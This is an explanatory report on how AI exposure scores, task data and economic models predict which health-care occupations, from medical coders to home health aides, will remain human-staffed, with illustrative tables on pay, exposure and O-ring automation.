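# Which Occupations Will Stay Human-Staffed as AI Automates Work, with Health Care as the Test Case

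## Jobs, tasks and what it means for an occupation to stay human-staffed

Artificial intelligence now does a good deal of the reading, writing and question-answering that employers used to pay people to do, and robots have begun to do some of the lifting and carrying. Economists and forecasters who study this change ask which occupations will still employ people as the machines improve, how many, and at what pay. Health care is a useful test case because a single hospital employs some people who work all day with text and others who work all day with patients' bodies.

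Around 1820 the English economist David Ricardo, who had at first welcomed machinery, came to fear that it would leave workers without jobs. Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, argued in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Ricardo was right about machines taking over the jobs of the day but wrong about employment. Imas pointed out that the share of Americans of prime working age who have a job is higher in 2026 than at any time except around 2000. In his account, goods became cheap, and people spent the money they had left over on services that other people provided. He offers this history as a sign of how hard prediction is, not as a promise that the same thing will happen again. It does show that knowing which jobs machines can do is not enough to forecast employment.

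### Occupations as bundles of tasks

Economists usually treat an occupation as a bundle of tasks, or single pieces of work such as charting a patient's vital signs. Imas gives the example of a doctor, who fills out insurance documents, phones pharmaceutical companies and sees patients. Imas says that seeing patients is not the main part of the job, though many doctors would disagree. Software could take over the insurance documents without replacing the doctor. *Employment Projections* (2026), from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, likewise describes occupations as "complex combinations of tasks", and adds that a new technology may change the mix of tasks in an occupation without changing the demand for it.

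To study this, researchers need to know each occupation's tasks. In the United States they usually use O*NET, the Occupational Information Network, a free database that the Labor Department sponsors. Each occupation has a page with its tasks, a score for how important each task is to the job, and survey answers about working conditions.

The O*NET database has data on 923 occupations and more than 19,000 task statements, according to the overview on its public website, O*NET OnLine. The compilers link those statements to about 2,000 detailed activities, which they group into 325 broader activities and then 41 general ones. This grouping is useful for research on AI because someone can judge once whether a machine can do an activity and apply the answer to every occupation that includes it. On the site, the compilers promise quarterly updates, but Imas told Patel that the database is "rarely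 updated" and "super low quality". Both claims about updates could be true, since a quarterly release need not refresh every page.

One entry, O*NET OnLine's *Home Health Aides*, supports some of the complaint. Feeding patients and helping them use the toilet are central to the job, but the entry lists them as new tasks with no importance score. When the survey asked how close to other people the work takes place, 80% of respondents answered "near touching", but 14% answered that they do not work within 100 feet of anyone, which is strange for a job that involves bathing patients. Errors like these carry over into any estimate of how much of an occupation AI can do. Importance scores also don't measure how long tasks take, so a machine that does half the listed tasks might free much less than half of the working day, or much more.

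Economists call it automation when a machine does a task in place of a person, and augmentation when it helps a person who still does the task. If software listens to a medical visit, writes the note and files it, the note is automated. If the doctor reads the draft, corrects a dose and signs it, the work is augmented. In practice, the line between the two depends on how carefully the doctor reads. Employment depends on all the tasks in a job, so knowing whether one task is automated or augmented isn't enough to predict what happens to employment. A tool that only helps coders may let three do the work of five, while one that fully automates a nurse's paperwork may give the nurse more time at the bedside without eliminating any jobs.

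Measures of "exposure" to AI often don't distinguish between tasks AI can assist with and tasks it can complete. Alongside its 2026 projections, the Bureau of Labor Statistics introduced AI exposure categories that combine theoretical exposure (the share of an occupation's work that a language model could in principle speed up greatly) with observed exposure (the share for which people have been observed using AI). The trade publication TechInformed reported that 206 occupations, including web developers and customer service representatives, fall in the highest category. It added that the ranking shows where AI can assist with or complete more of the tasks, not which jobs will disappear. Two occupations in the same category may therefore fare quite differently.

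### Three meanings of a durable job

People who call a job safe from AI may mean that some people will still work in it, however few; that the number of jobs will not fall much; or that workers will keep their pay and their current share of income. "Human-staffed" means only the first. People arguing about AI and work often offer evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another.

An occupation can stay human-staffed while employing fewer people at lower pay. A hypothetical clinic, for example, takes in $4 million a year and employs ten registered nurses at $90,000 each, close to the national median of $93,600 for May 2024 in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Registered Nurses*. The clinic buys software that answers patients' messages, drafts the nurses' notes and calls patients after they leave the hospital. The law still requires a nurse to give infusions, so the clinic needs some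 nurses, but four can now do the work of ten. Other clinics have bought the same software, many nurses are looking for jobs, and pay falls to $75,000.

| The clinic | Nurses | Pay of each | Nurses' total pay | Clinic's income | Nurses' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 10 | $90,000 | $900,000 | $4 million | 22.5% |
| After, with the same number of patients | 4 | $75,000 | $300,000 | $4 million | 7.5% |
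| After, with two and a half times the patients | 10 | $75,000 | $750,000 | $10 million | 7.5% |
| After, if the remaining work needs scarce skills | 4 | $120,000 | $480,000 | $4 million | 12% |

With the same number of patients, a nurse still gives every infusion, so the occupation is as human-staffed as before. But six of the ten nursing jobs are gone, nurses' share of the clinic's income has fallen by two thirds, and the $600,000 they no longer earn goes to the software company and the clinic's owners. Suppose instead that the town had a long waiting list, so the clinic can see two and a half times as many patients at the old price. It then needs ten nurses again, but their pay and their share of the income remain below their old levels. Pay can also rise. If the infusions turn out to be difficult and few nurses can do them, the four who remain earn more than before, even though the other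 six have lost their jobs.

Imas told Patel that machines completely replaced American telephone operators between 1920 and 1940. The change took twenty years even though the technology already existed. Most of the operators found other work, but at lower pay, and many were underemployed. The loss of their jobs would barely have shown in total employment figures.

The labour share, the part of national income paid to workers rather than to owners of capital, is the national counterpart of the last column. It has been roughly 60% for a very long time. Imas finds it "incredibly surprising" that it stayed at that level through industrialisation, and economists disagree about whether it has fallen over the past two or three decades or whether changes in accounting only make it look that way. A country's labour share could fall even if all its nurses kept their jobs, if income from machines grew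 faster than wages.

### Health care and the six test occupations

Health care is large enough that changes in its employment matter to the whole labour market. In *The Employment Situation* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported 24.0 million private jobs in health care and social assistance in October 2026, about 15% of all US jobs outside farming. Of these, 18.6 million were in health care itself and 5.4 million were in social assistance, which includes child care and services for elderly and disabled people. The survey counts jobs, so a nurse who works at two hospitals appears twice, and it leaves out aides whom families hire directly. The economy as a whole lost jobs in November, as Rainey (2026) reported in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, but the sector was still growing.

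That growth makes health care harder to interpret as a test, because an ageing population would increase the number of jobs even if AI were taking over much of the work. Licences and insurers also shape medicine more than most office work, so a finding about nurses may not apply to accountants. Health care is still useful as a test because it combines work that AI already does well with work that needs hands, a patient's trust or a state licence. Six occupations cover most of that range.

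Medical secretaries and coders can do their jobs without touching a patient. A secretary works by telephone and computer, booking visits, checking whether an insurer will pay and passing messages to the clinical staff. A coder reads doctors' notes and turns each diagnosis and procedure into the standard code that insurers use for payment. Nearly all of this work involves text and short conversations. It requires judgement when a note is ambiguous, or when a caller asking for an appointment next week needs emergency care.

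Radiologists are physicians who interpret X-rays and other scans. They compare an image with older ones, decide whether a shadow matters and dictate a report. This work relies mostly on visual judgement and produces mostly text. Many radiologists rarely meet the patient, but they discuss findings with other doctors. Some also use the scanner to guide a needle into a tumour, which is delicate physical work.

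A primary care physician's job combines many kinds of tasks. In short visits, the doctor asks what is wrong, listens to a chest or presses on an abdomen, decides whether to treat, test, refer or wait, and explains the decision to a patient who may be unhappy with it. Between visits and after hours, the doctor answers messages, renews prescriptions and fills out insurance forms. A psychotherapist treats clients by talking with them. The therapist sees one client after another in sessions of about an hour, writes notes in between, and has almost no physical contact with clients. Occasionally, the therapist must judge whether a client is in danger.

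Registered nurses held about 3.4 million jobs in 2024, 59% of them in hospitals, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. A nurse assesses patients, records symptoms, gives medicines, runs equipment, consults doctors and teaches families what to do at home. Nurses also lift and turn people, often enough that back injuries are a known hazard of the job. A nurse can work with text, make judgements, talk with people and do physical work all within the same ten minutes, which makes these tasks hard to separate. Every nurse needs a state licence, including educators and administrators who see no patients.

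Home health aides look after ill or disabled people where they live, supervised by licensed nursing staff who are mostly somewhere else. Their work is the most physical of the six occupations, yet the core task that O*NET OnLine scores highest for importance is keeping records of the patient's condition, at 87 out of 100. Helping patients in and out of beds, baths and wheelchairs scores 85, bathing them 82, and talking or reading to them 77. A language model might keep the records very well, but few families hire an aide for record-keeping. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports in *Home Health and Personal Care Aides* that home health aides and personal care aides, whose work is similar, together held 4.35 million jobs in 2024, at a median of $34,900 a year. Many people would name the occupation as one of the safest from AI, but it pays well under half of what nurses earn.

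### What the machines can do, and four views of what follows

At the end of 2026, the most capable AI systems work as agents, which are language models that plan steps and carry them out with software tools, alone or in teams. They often finish programming work that would take a skilled person a day or more. They also read long records, draft letters and hold spoken conversations, so in principle they can attempt most of the text-based work in all six occupations. Robots are further behind, because they do well in places prepared for them, such as a production line, but much less well in a cluttered bathroom with a frail person who may slip.

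People who write about the future of work give four reasons why a human might keep a job as AI automates work. Some hold that durable jobs consist of tasks AI cannot do. Others expect people to keep jobs that AI could partly do because of human necessity, which is a legal, relational or physical reason why a person must deliver the service. Imas emphasizes buyers, who may choose to pay for a human being. He uses the term "relational sector" for goods and services that people value partly because a human provides them. He would include a doctor whose every other task had been automated, provided that patients paid more to hear the diagnosis from a person. The bleakest view is that human work will remain only where it is not worth automating, because using the machines elsewhere would be more valuable.

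An aide might still be bathing a patient in 2040 for several reasons. Perhaps no robot can do it safely. Perhaps the programme that pays for the care requires a person, or the patient wants one and will pay extra. Or perhaps a robot could do the job, but an aide at about $17 an hour costs less. Any of these reasons would keep an aide in the job today, but they would not all hold if circumstances changed. A cheap robot that bathed people safely would remove the safety and cost reasons. The patient's preference would remain, as would the programme's rule until somebody rewrote it.

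The views also differ on what kind of durability to expect. If buyers want human beings, carers' pay could rise as everyone else grows richer. If people keep only the work that is not worth using machines for, nearly everyone might have a job while labour's share of income shrank towards zero. A legal requirement can keep nurses in a clinic without determining how many the clinic employs.

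## The view that durable jobs consist of tasks AI cannot do

People who hold this view expect the safest jobs to be those with the fewest tasks a machine can do, because a hospital cannot replace a nurse with a machine that is unable to do the nurse's work. Legislatures may repeal licensing rules and patients may get used to chatbots, but neither change would let a hospital replace a nurse until a machine can write the chart, teach the patient or change the dressing.

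The spread of office computers is good evidence for this view. The Pew Research Center looked at US occupations outside farming, ranked by how much of the work was routine. Of the 15 most routine, only cashiers made up a larger share of employment in 2005 than in 1980, compared with 10 of the 15 least routine. People also use language models mostly for tasks the models are judged able to help with. Anthropic matched people's use of its Claude models to lists of work tasks, and 97% of that use was for tasks that earlier raters had judged a language model could speed up.

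### From explicit rules to engineering bottlenecks

The modern version of the idea comes from *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, by the economists Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003). They called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit programmed rules, such as monitoring the temperature of a steel line. Other tasks are hard to program because people cannot state the rules they follow. Their two examples were driving through city traffic and reading the scrawl on a personal cheque.

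To test the idea, they combined government descriptions of jobs with census and survey data for 1960 to 1998. From the 1970s, American workers spent less effort on routine tasks and more on analysis and dealing with people. The shift was concentrated in industries that were computerising quickly. The same industries changed little in the 1960s, before most offices had computers, which makes it more likely that computers caused the later shift.

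By this test, a medical coder who looks up the code for a plainly stated diagnosis is doing routine work, while a psychotherapist or primary care physician does mostly nonroutine work. An aide bathing a frail patient does nonroutine manual work, which Autor and colleagues largely left out of their model because computers neither replaced it nor helped with it much.

Ten years later, two Oxford researchers, Frey and Osborne (2013), assumed that computers could do more. In *The Future of Employment*, they estimated the probability that computers could take over each of 702 occupations. They judged a subset of the occupations themselves, then trained a statistical classifier to extend those judgements to the rest, using features such as how much finger dexterity and persuasion each job requires. They estimated that about 47% of US employment was at risk. Their *Future of Employment Presentation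 Slides* list three bottlenecks that they expected to limit automation: social intelligence, creativity, and perception and manipulation.

Care work involves at least two of these, and it scored as very safe. In a list reproduced by the Johner Institut (2015), the probability of automation was 0.009 for registered nurses, 0.0047 for clinical, counselling and school psychologists, and 0.0042 for physicians and surgeons. According to the slides, hospitals would probably get automated workers long before homes did, which favours home health aides.

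British occupations that Frey and Osborne rated least automatable gained about 3.5 million jobs between 2001 and 2015, while the riskier ones lost more than 800,000, according to slides from the consultancy Deloitte, also titled *The future of employment*. These figures are consistent with the forecast, but most of those years came before it was made, so they mainly show that the scores fitted an existing trend.

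The larger difficulty is that the set of tasks AI cannot do keeps shrinking. Machines now drive through city traffic, read handwriting, and hold conversations well enough that social intelligence is a much weaker barrier to automation than it looked in 2013. Frey and Osborne's estimate that psychologists had a 0.0047 probability of being automated was based on the machines they could foresee at the time.

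### How Eloundou and colleagues score a job

The most widely used scores of exposure to language models come from *GPTs are GPTs*, a 2023 paper by Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI. For each of the 19,265 task statements then in O*NET, they asked whether a language model could cut the time a person needs for the task by at least half, with no loss of quality that the recipient would notice or care about.

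A task scores 1 if a language model alone, used through something like ChatGPT, could save that much time. It scores 0.5 if the model would first need extra software built around it, and 0 if even that would not be enough. The half score reflects the extra investment the software would require. The researchers averaged the task scores for each occupation, giving tasks that O*NET marks as core twice the weight of supplemental ones.

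The raters were GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, the researchers, and annotators experienced in reviewing OpenAI's models. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that the human raters did not come from a wide range of occupations. On these scores, about 80% of American workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% had at least half. The researchers deliberately did not distinguish between helping a worker and displacing one. They called the 50% threshold for counting a task as exposed "somewhat arbitrary".

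Better-paid jobs tended to score higher on exposure to AI. Frey and Osborne's approach had ranked physicians among the safest workers in the economy, but the newer scores rated much professional work as exposed because professionals read and write a great deal.

### How Anthropic measures use

In March 2026, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic published a measure they called observed exposure. It starts from the same tasks but counts only those for which people have been using Claude at work. According to *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026), a task counts as 0 unless it appears at least 100 times in Anthropic's data on work-related use and has a score of 0.5 or 1 from Eloundou and colleagues.

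A task that passes counts in full if Claude does it automatically, half if Claude only assists a person, and somewhere in between if Claude does some of each. The occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by Claude's estimates of the time each one takes.

The two measures can differ widely, as a hypothetical nursing job shows. The nurse spends 30% of the day on charting, which a language model alone could speed up greatly, though the hospital uses AI only to assist. The nurse spends another 20% teaching patients, which a model would need extra software to speed up, and Anthropic's data show no AI use for this task. The remaining 50% is bedside care, which no language model can speed up.

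| Task | Share of time | Theoretical score | Adds to theoretical exposure | Weight for use | Adds to observed exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charting | 30% | 1 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Teaching patients | 20% | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Bedside care | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole job | 100% | | 0.40 | | 0.15 |

Theoretical exposure discounts teaching because it needs extra software, while observed exposure discounts a task only when a person is still involved. The observed 0.15 is therefore not strictly a portion of the theoretical 0.40. If software came to do all the charting and teaching without help, both tasks would count in full, and observed exposure would be 0.50, higher than the theoretical figure.

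The same problem affects Anthropic's best-known comparison. In computer and mathematical jobs, Anthropic put theoretical capability at 94% of tasks and observed coverage at 33%. The 94% probably gives full credit to tasks that need extra software. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) gives those tasks half credit and reports an average of 0.741 for these occupations, although it weights every occupation equally and Anthropic weighted by employment. On either figure, people were using Claude for a much smaller share of tasks than AI was rated capable of doing.

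Some of the gap is due to slow adoption. Raters gave the full score to authorising drug refills and sending prescription details to pharmacies, yet Anthropic had not observed Claude doing it. A clinic would have to connect the model to its records, satisfy the law and have somebody check the output. Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, which simulated workers using a chatbot and recorded the time saved at each step. Actual use of Claude was low for 79% of the tasks with substantial time savings. Apart from limits built into chatbots, such as having no body, the main obstacles were privacy and proprietary systems, both of which are common obstacles in hospitals.

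But some of the gap arises because the data come from only one company. If a hospital's software drafts nurses' notes with a competitor's model, that use won't appear in Anthropic's data. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, tested how much the data source matters by changing only the platform that supplied the usage data. The estimated effect on employment after ChatGPT's release changed by a factor of 1.9, and one vendor's consumer and business channels gave estimates with opposite signs.

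Observed exposure also depends on the older scores. If raters in 2023 judged that a language model could not speed up a task, the task counts as 0 however often people now use Claude for it. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) concludes that such a hybrid score is not independent evidence of how widely people have adopted AI.

### How far raters disagree

The raters often disagreed even in 2023. On the measure with the half score, GPT-4 and the human annotators gave the same answer 65.6% of the time. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) gave three newer models the same instructions and tasks. Agreement between raters was as low as 57%, and average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6. In Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, Yin put the range at 14% to 51% of the average job's tasks. One model rated 3% of occupations as high-risk,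 and another rated 51%.

Studies disagree on whether the models rank jobs in the same order. Yin said that their rankings "barely correlate", but Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2026) found much closer agreement in *Nine Raters, One Index*. They asked nine models to rate 44 common work activities in each of 25 British occupational groups, and the rank correlations between models ran from 0.74 to 0.92, where 1 would mean identical order. The level of the scores varied between models as much as it did in Yin's work, with the share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 ranging from under 0.1% to 38%.

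The wording of the question may explain part of the conflict. The original instructions require a single category, but Henseke and colleagues let each model spread its answer over several. When they tried the original instructions, the ratings agreed with the same model's other ratings at only 0.57, less than any two of the nine models agreed with each other. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) also reports fairly stable results. It measures how well AI could learn tasks by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, and each of its three rating models gave a zero to 43% or 44% of tasks. With a carefully built question, the order of jobs seems fairly dependable, but the number of "highly exposed" jobs does not.

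Exposure scores also depend on which version of a model produces them. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) found that going back to an earlier version of a model changed which roles looked most exposed more than switching to another company's model did. Henseke and colleagues likewise found that versions of Google's model differed from one another about as much as models from different companies. When a new model gives different scores, it is therefore hard to tell whether AI has improved or the new model rates jobs differently.

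*AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Yin's models disagreed most about supervisors and about jobs that combine cognitive and physical work, a description that fits nursing well. The models that rated public-sector tasks disagreed most about administrative and clerical duties, such as those of a medical secretary. Scores for purely physical work vary less, so they are probably most reliable for the physical side of an aide's job.

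Averaging many raters' scores reduces random error but not errors they all share. Language models were trained on much of the same public discussion about which jobs AI will take, and their ratings may repeat it. Rai (2026) argues in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?* that the scores of Eloundou and colleagues largely capture how cognitive a job is. If so, a high score for medical coders shows little more than that their work is cognitive.

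*Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) proposes, as a remedy, that researchers base ratings on outside sources, let anyone inspect the ratings, and repeat them periodically. With retrieved documents, a model gave different ratings across randomness settings less than 1.6% of the time. This shows that the ratings are repeatable, but they could still be consistently wrong.

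### How cut-offs change the count

Researchers also have to choose how much time a machine must save. When Henseke and colleagues raised this threshold from 25% to 50%, the share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 fell from 29% to 4%, but the ranking of jobs hardly changed.

The half score for tasks that need extra software matters even more. Mouchel and colleagues had seven models re-rate the O*NET tasks using news reports, research abstracts and facts about each workplace, then varied the credit for tasks that need extra software from zero to full. The table varies the credit in the same way for the invented nurse.

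| Credit for tasks that need extra software | Invented nurse's score | US workers in jobs above 0.5, 2023 scores | US workers in jobs above 0.5, new scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 5.5 million | 13.9 million |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 36.2 million | 39.0 million |
| 1 | 0.50 | 74.1 million | 48.7 million |

The new scores put more than twice as many workers above the line as the old ones when no credit is given, and about a third fewer when full credit is given. Nothing about AI differs between the rows. Mouchel and colleagues say that evidence cannot settle how much credit is right, because the answer depends on what the index is for. That seems correct for a count of jobs exposed today. But a forecast depends a good deal on whether hospitals will buy the software, which researchers could investigate.

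The new raters also gave lower scores to in-person work. In a version the researchers adjusted to match Claude use, the score for paediatricians fell from 0.48 to 0.05. Some of that drop may reflect who uses Claude, because the adjustment favoured models that gave low scores.

### What O*NET's age and quality do to the scores

All of these ratings depend on the task lists. O*NET's compilers promise quarterly updates, and Lund and colleagues count twelve since 2023, in which the compilers re-rated, dropped or added tasks. But the updates cover occupations unevenly, and *Extracting O*NET Features from the NLx Corpus* (2025) reports that the data for the occupations longest without an update dated from 2006. The paper also cautions that O*NET was never designed to track change over time, and cites a 2010 warning from epidemiologists about O*NET's poor statistical power.

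An old task list can make a job's exposure score too high or too low. It may include paperwork that software already handles, which raises the score, or leave out new work, such as checking a note that AI has drafted. The 2023 ratings are also out of date. The human raters judged then that a language model alone could greatly speed up at least half of the tasks in only 2.3% of occupations. Wan and colleagues, using simulations, put the share at 47% for chatbots in 2026. They used a different method, so better models explain only part of the increase.

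Short descriptions cause mistakes too. O*NET links both casino cashiers and online merchants to the activity "execute sales or other financial transactions", though the cashier does it in person and the merchant at a computer. Human raters in 2023 mostly saw such activities without knowing which occupation they belonged to. Eloundou and colleagues also admitted that ignoring each task's importance gave odd results, such as fairly high exposure for barbers.

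Task lists also leave out part of the working day. The 44 activities in the British survey cover only about a third of working hours. When Henseke and colleagues assumed that AI could do everything in the other two thirds, their index was hardly better than chance at predicting which workers reported using AI. For a nurse, the missing time might include noticing that a patient is quieter than yesterday, which rarely appears on a list as a separate task.

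### Why exposure cannot say whether a job shrinks or grows

Even if all these measurements were right, the invented nurse's score of 0.40 would not mean that 40% of the work disappears. A score of 1 for charting means that charting takes at most half as long with AI, which frees at least 15% of the nurse's hours. A ward with ten such nurses could do the same work with eight and a half, or keep all ten and care for about 18% more patients. The exposure score is the same in both cases. Which one happens depends, as with the clinic's infusion nurses, on whether more patients are waiting.

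Autor, Levy and Murnane had built this possibility into their model in 2003. In a simple version of it, with equal weight on both kinds of work,

output = √((R + C) × N)

where R is routine labour, C is computing power and N is nonroutine labour. Computers replace routine workers one for one, because R and C are added together. But the sum is multiplied by N, so cheap computing makes nonroutine work more productive. If R + C becomes four times as large, an additional hour of nonroutine work produces twice as much as before. A nurse with instant, accurate charts may be worth more to the hospital, and the hospital may want more of them.

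How exposure is spread across a job's tasks also matters, and an average score doesn't show this. Anthropic cites work by Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb on jobs in which every task must go well for the result to have any value. In such jobs, employment might change only once AI has reached all of the tasks. Other economists found that exposure lowers demand for workers on average, but that concentrating it in a few tasks can offset the effect. A nurse and a coder could both score 0.40, for example, but the nurse's exposure is concentrated if AI takes over all the charting and none of the bedside care, while the coder's is spread out if AI makes every task somewhat faster.

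Pay depends partly on which tasks remain after automation. A medical coder left with only the ambiguous notes may earn more, like the clinic's nurses when their remaining work needed scarce skills. But if the software handles the ambiguous notes and the coder only confirms the results, an employer can hire someone with less training and pay less.

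## The view that law, relationships and physical work keep people in jobs AI could partly do

People who hold this view expect a job to last if the tasks left over after AI has done its part need a person, even if those tasks fill only a small part of the day. Court reporters, for example, rank among the five occupations most exposed to AI on some measures because they turn speech into text, but in most American jurisdictions a person still has to certify each transcript (Richmond, 2026, *The AI jobs transition framework*).

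Richmond is a labour economist at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. The framework covers 921 American occupations with about 148 million jobs and is meant to separate the exposed jobs that AI might take over from those it will change or even expand.

### Why a service might need a person

Richmond had GPT-5.4, an OpenAI language model, sort the occupations by the main reason, if any, that a person must deliver the service. The reason is regulatory if a licensed person must approve a decision or somebody must answer for the result, relational if the value of the service depends on trust, care, teaching or persuasion, and physical if somebody has to act in the real world, as when an aide bathes a patient. Customers' preference for a human doesn't count by itself, so Richmond does not treat customer service representatives as necessary just because many callers would rather talk to a person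 than to a chatbot.

Many occupations qualify on more than one ground. Richmond gives each a single label, choosing physical necessity first, then regulatory, then relational. Nurses therefore count as physical, although they also need a licence and their patients' trust. Medical coders may not qualify on any of these grounds.

### Where the framework places jobs

Richmond combines necessity with estimates of how much of the work AI could do and how much more of the service people would buy if it became cheaper. Richmond also considers whether people already use AI for the work, mostly to check the other estimates. The examples in the table come from OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), a summary for general readers.

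| Outcome | Share of US jobs | What puts a job there | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher automation risk | 18% | High exposure, weak need for a person, too little extra demand | Data-entry clerks, some administrative staff |
| Reorganised | 24% | High exposure, strong need for a person, too little extra demand | Lawyers, accountants, teachers |
| Growing with AI | 12% | High exposure, enough extra demand to add jobs | Tutors, mental-health counsellors |
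| Less immediate change | 46% | No clear near-term effect, usually because exposure is low | Electricians, roofers |

Richmond describes these shares as a map of where pressure may appear first, and says they are not forecasts of job losses.

The order of the steps is clearest in *The AI jobs transition framework for the EU* (2026), Richmond's European version. If AI could affect less than half of the work, the job goes straight into the group with less immediate change. Otherwise, Richmond estimates what would happen to employment if workers became 10% more productive at the exposed tasks. Jobs that would gain employment count as growing. Human necessity comes in only for the remaining jobs, where it separates the reorganised ones from those at higher risk. (Jobs that would lose less than half a percent of employment count as reorganised even if they don't need a person.)

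Human necessity therefore matters less in the framework than its name suggests. Under the European rule, jobs face less immediate change because AI can't do enough of the work, which is the first view's argument. Necessity keeps people in the reorganised jobs, but Richmond expects many of these occupations may shrink, much as the clinic still needed some infusion nurses but not ten.

A job's group also depends a good deal on the cut-off. Richmond gives full credit to tasks that need extra software, so the invented nurse has an exposure of exactly 50%. Slightly less charting would put the job in the group with less immediate change, and slightly more could put it in the reorganised group, even though the nurse's licence and patients would be the same.

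Accounts of the framework disagree on where health jobs and software developers belong. In *Even OpenAi's top economist thinks the AI job apocalypse is overstated*, MarketWatch reporter Kollmeyer listed health care among the fields with less immediate change. But OpenAI's summary suggests that mental-health counsellors and some other health professionals could gain jobs, since many people can't afford their services now. Richmond rates demand for software developers' work among the most responsive to price, which points towards growth, and Kollmeyer reported it that way. OpenAI's summary instead puts developers with the reorganised jobs.

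### How losing some tasks can make the others more valuable

An employer may value a worker more after AI takes over part of the job. The reasoning comes from economist Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Where every step has to go well, doing one step better makes it more worthwhile to do the others well. Autor applied this to automation in 2015. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes him as writing that tasks automation can't take over "are generally complemented by it".

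Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, built a model of how a worker divides a fixed number of hours among several tasks. The algebra appears in an essay by Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*. The quality of each task is proportional to the time the worker spends on it, and output is all the qualities multiplied together. Suppose there are n tasks and software takes over k of them. If each task's quality was 1 before, and the software's quality is q, then

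output = qᵏ × (n ÷ (n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

A primary care doctor might spend two hours a day on each of four tasks: asking about symptoms, examining patients, explaining treatment and writing notes. If software writes the notes as well as the doctor did, the doctor can spend two hours and forty minutes on each of the other three. Each improves by a third, so output rises to 4/3 × 4/3 × 4/3, or about 2.37 times its old level.

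| Tasks the software does | Doctor's hours on each remaining task | Output if the software is as good as the doctor was | Output if it is half as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2⅔ | 2.37 | 1.19 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 4 | none | 1 | 0.06 |

The clinic would be better off even if the software's notes were only half as good as the doctor's, because the time the doctor saves more than makes up for the lower quality. The clinic breaks even when the notes are 42% as good. But if it gives the same software a second task, it loses everything it gained from the first.

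When good software does three tasks, output is 4 with the doctor and 1 without. This gives the clinic a reason to pay the doctor more, and Gans and Goldfarb find that labour income can rise while automation is partial. They conclude that the usual exposure indices, which add up tasks one by one, overstate how many workers AI will displace when tasks depend on each other. The doctor's advantage lasts only until software reaches a quality of 4 on the last task, the level the doctor reaches by spending the whole day on it.

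The size of these gains depends on the assumption that a doctor who listens for twice as long understands the patient twice as well, which is probably too generous. If quality rose with the square root of time, automating the notes would raise output by 54%, not 137%. The clinic might also fill the free hours with more appointments instead of longer ones, and its need for doctors would then depend on how many more appointments people wanted.

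Imas adds that employers have more reason to automate jobs with few tasks. A firm that spent $10 million to automate a task could stop paying for the whole job if that was the only task people still did, but it would still need the worker if nineteen others remained. Imas therefore worries more about truck drivers than about management consultants, who score higher on exposure. By the same reasoning, a medical coder is more at risk than a primary care doctor with the same score. A reader of the essay pointed out that the O-ring kind of protection could end abruptly, since workers would become more valuable with each task they lost until software took the last one.

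The model also assumes that firms can split work between people and machines wherever they like. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), Demirer, Horton and Immorlica studied production as a sequence of steps and found that it may be best for a firm to give AI a step that people do better, because AI is already doing the steps around it. A hospital might have software draft a note, code it and send the claim, even if a person would make fewer coding mistakes. They also found that, in practice, AI is more likely to do a step when it does the neighbouring ones.

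People may also keep their jobs because splitting up the work would cost too much. Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* calls a job a "strong bundle" if separating its tasks is expensive. One reason it can be expensive is that nobody can tell in advance which requests will be difficult. At a large Chinese customer service firm that had used its own AI model for two years, a senior manager said that constantly switching between AI and people would cost too much. A call to a medical secretary might likewise start as a routine booking and turn into a description of chest pain. The cost of switching may protect the secretary, unless the software handles such calls well enough for the clinic to leave the whole call to it.

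### Why it matters which tasks AI takes

In the O-ring example, the clinic gains a lot from having somebody do the one remaining task well. The doctor won't necessarily earn more, though, because pay depends on how many other people can do that task. If the task is asking about symptoms and a nurse can do it equally well, the clinic can hire a nurse instead.

Autor and Thompson, in *Beyond Job Displacement*, make this argument using the history of accounting and inventory clerks since about 1980. Software took over accounting clerks' filing and simple arithmetic, leaving them with the harder problems. Fewer people were qualified for the job, wages rose 39%, and employment fell 32%. Scanners and software took over inventory clerks' tracking and pricing, which had needed the most training. Nearly anyone could do the counting and stocking that remained, and wages fell 13% while employment rose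 175%.

The growth of online shopping must account for some of those extra inventory jobs, so comparing the two clerk occupations doesn't prove much on its own. Autor and Thompson also tracked 303 occupations from 1980 to 2018. They measured the expertise each task required by how specialised the words in its description were. When an occupation's expertise requirements rose by one standard deviation, a common measure of spread, its wages rose by 18%. Employment tended to move the other way, because higher requirements left fewer people qualified.

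Autor and Thompson expect downward pressure on doctors' wages if AI becomes able to diagnose complex conditions. Nurse practitioners, who are nurses with advanced training, could then take on work that only doctors do now and earn more, if the law lets them. Home health aides' pay, which is already low, could fall if software kept their records, because record-keeping is probably one of the more skilled parts of the job and more people could do the rest.

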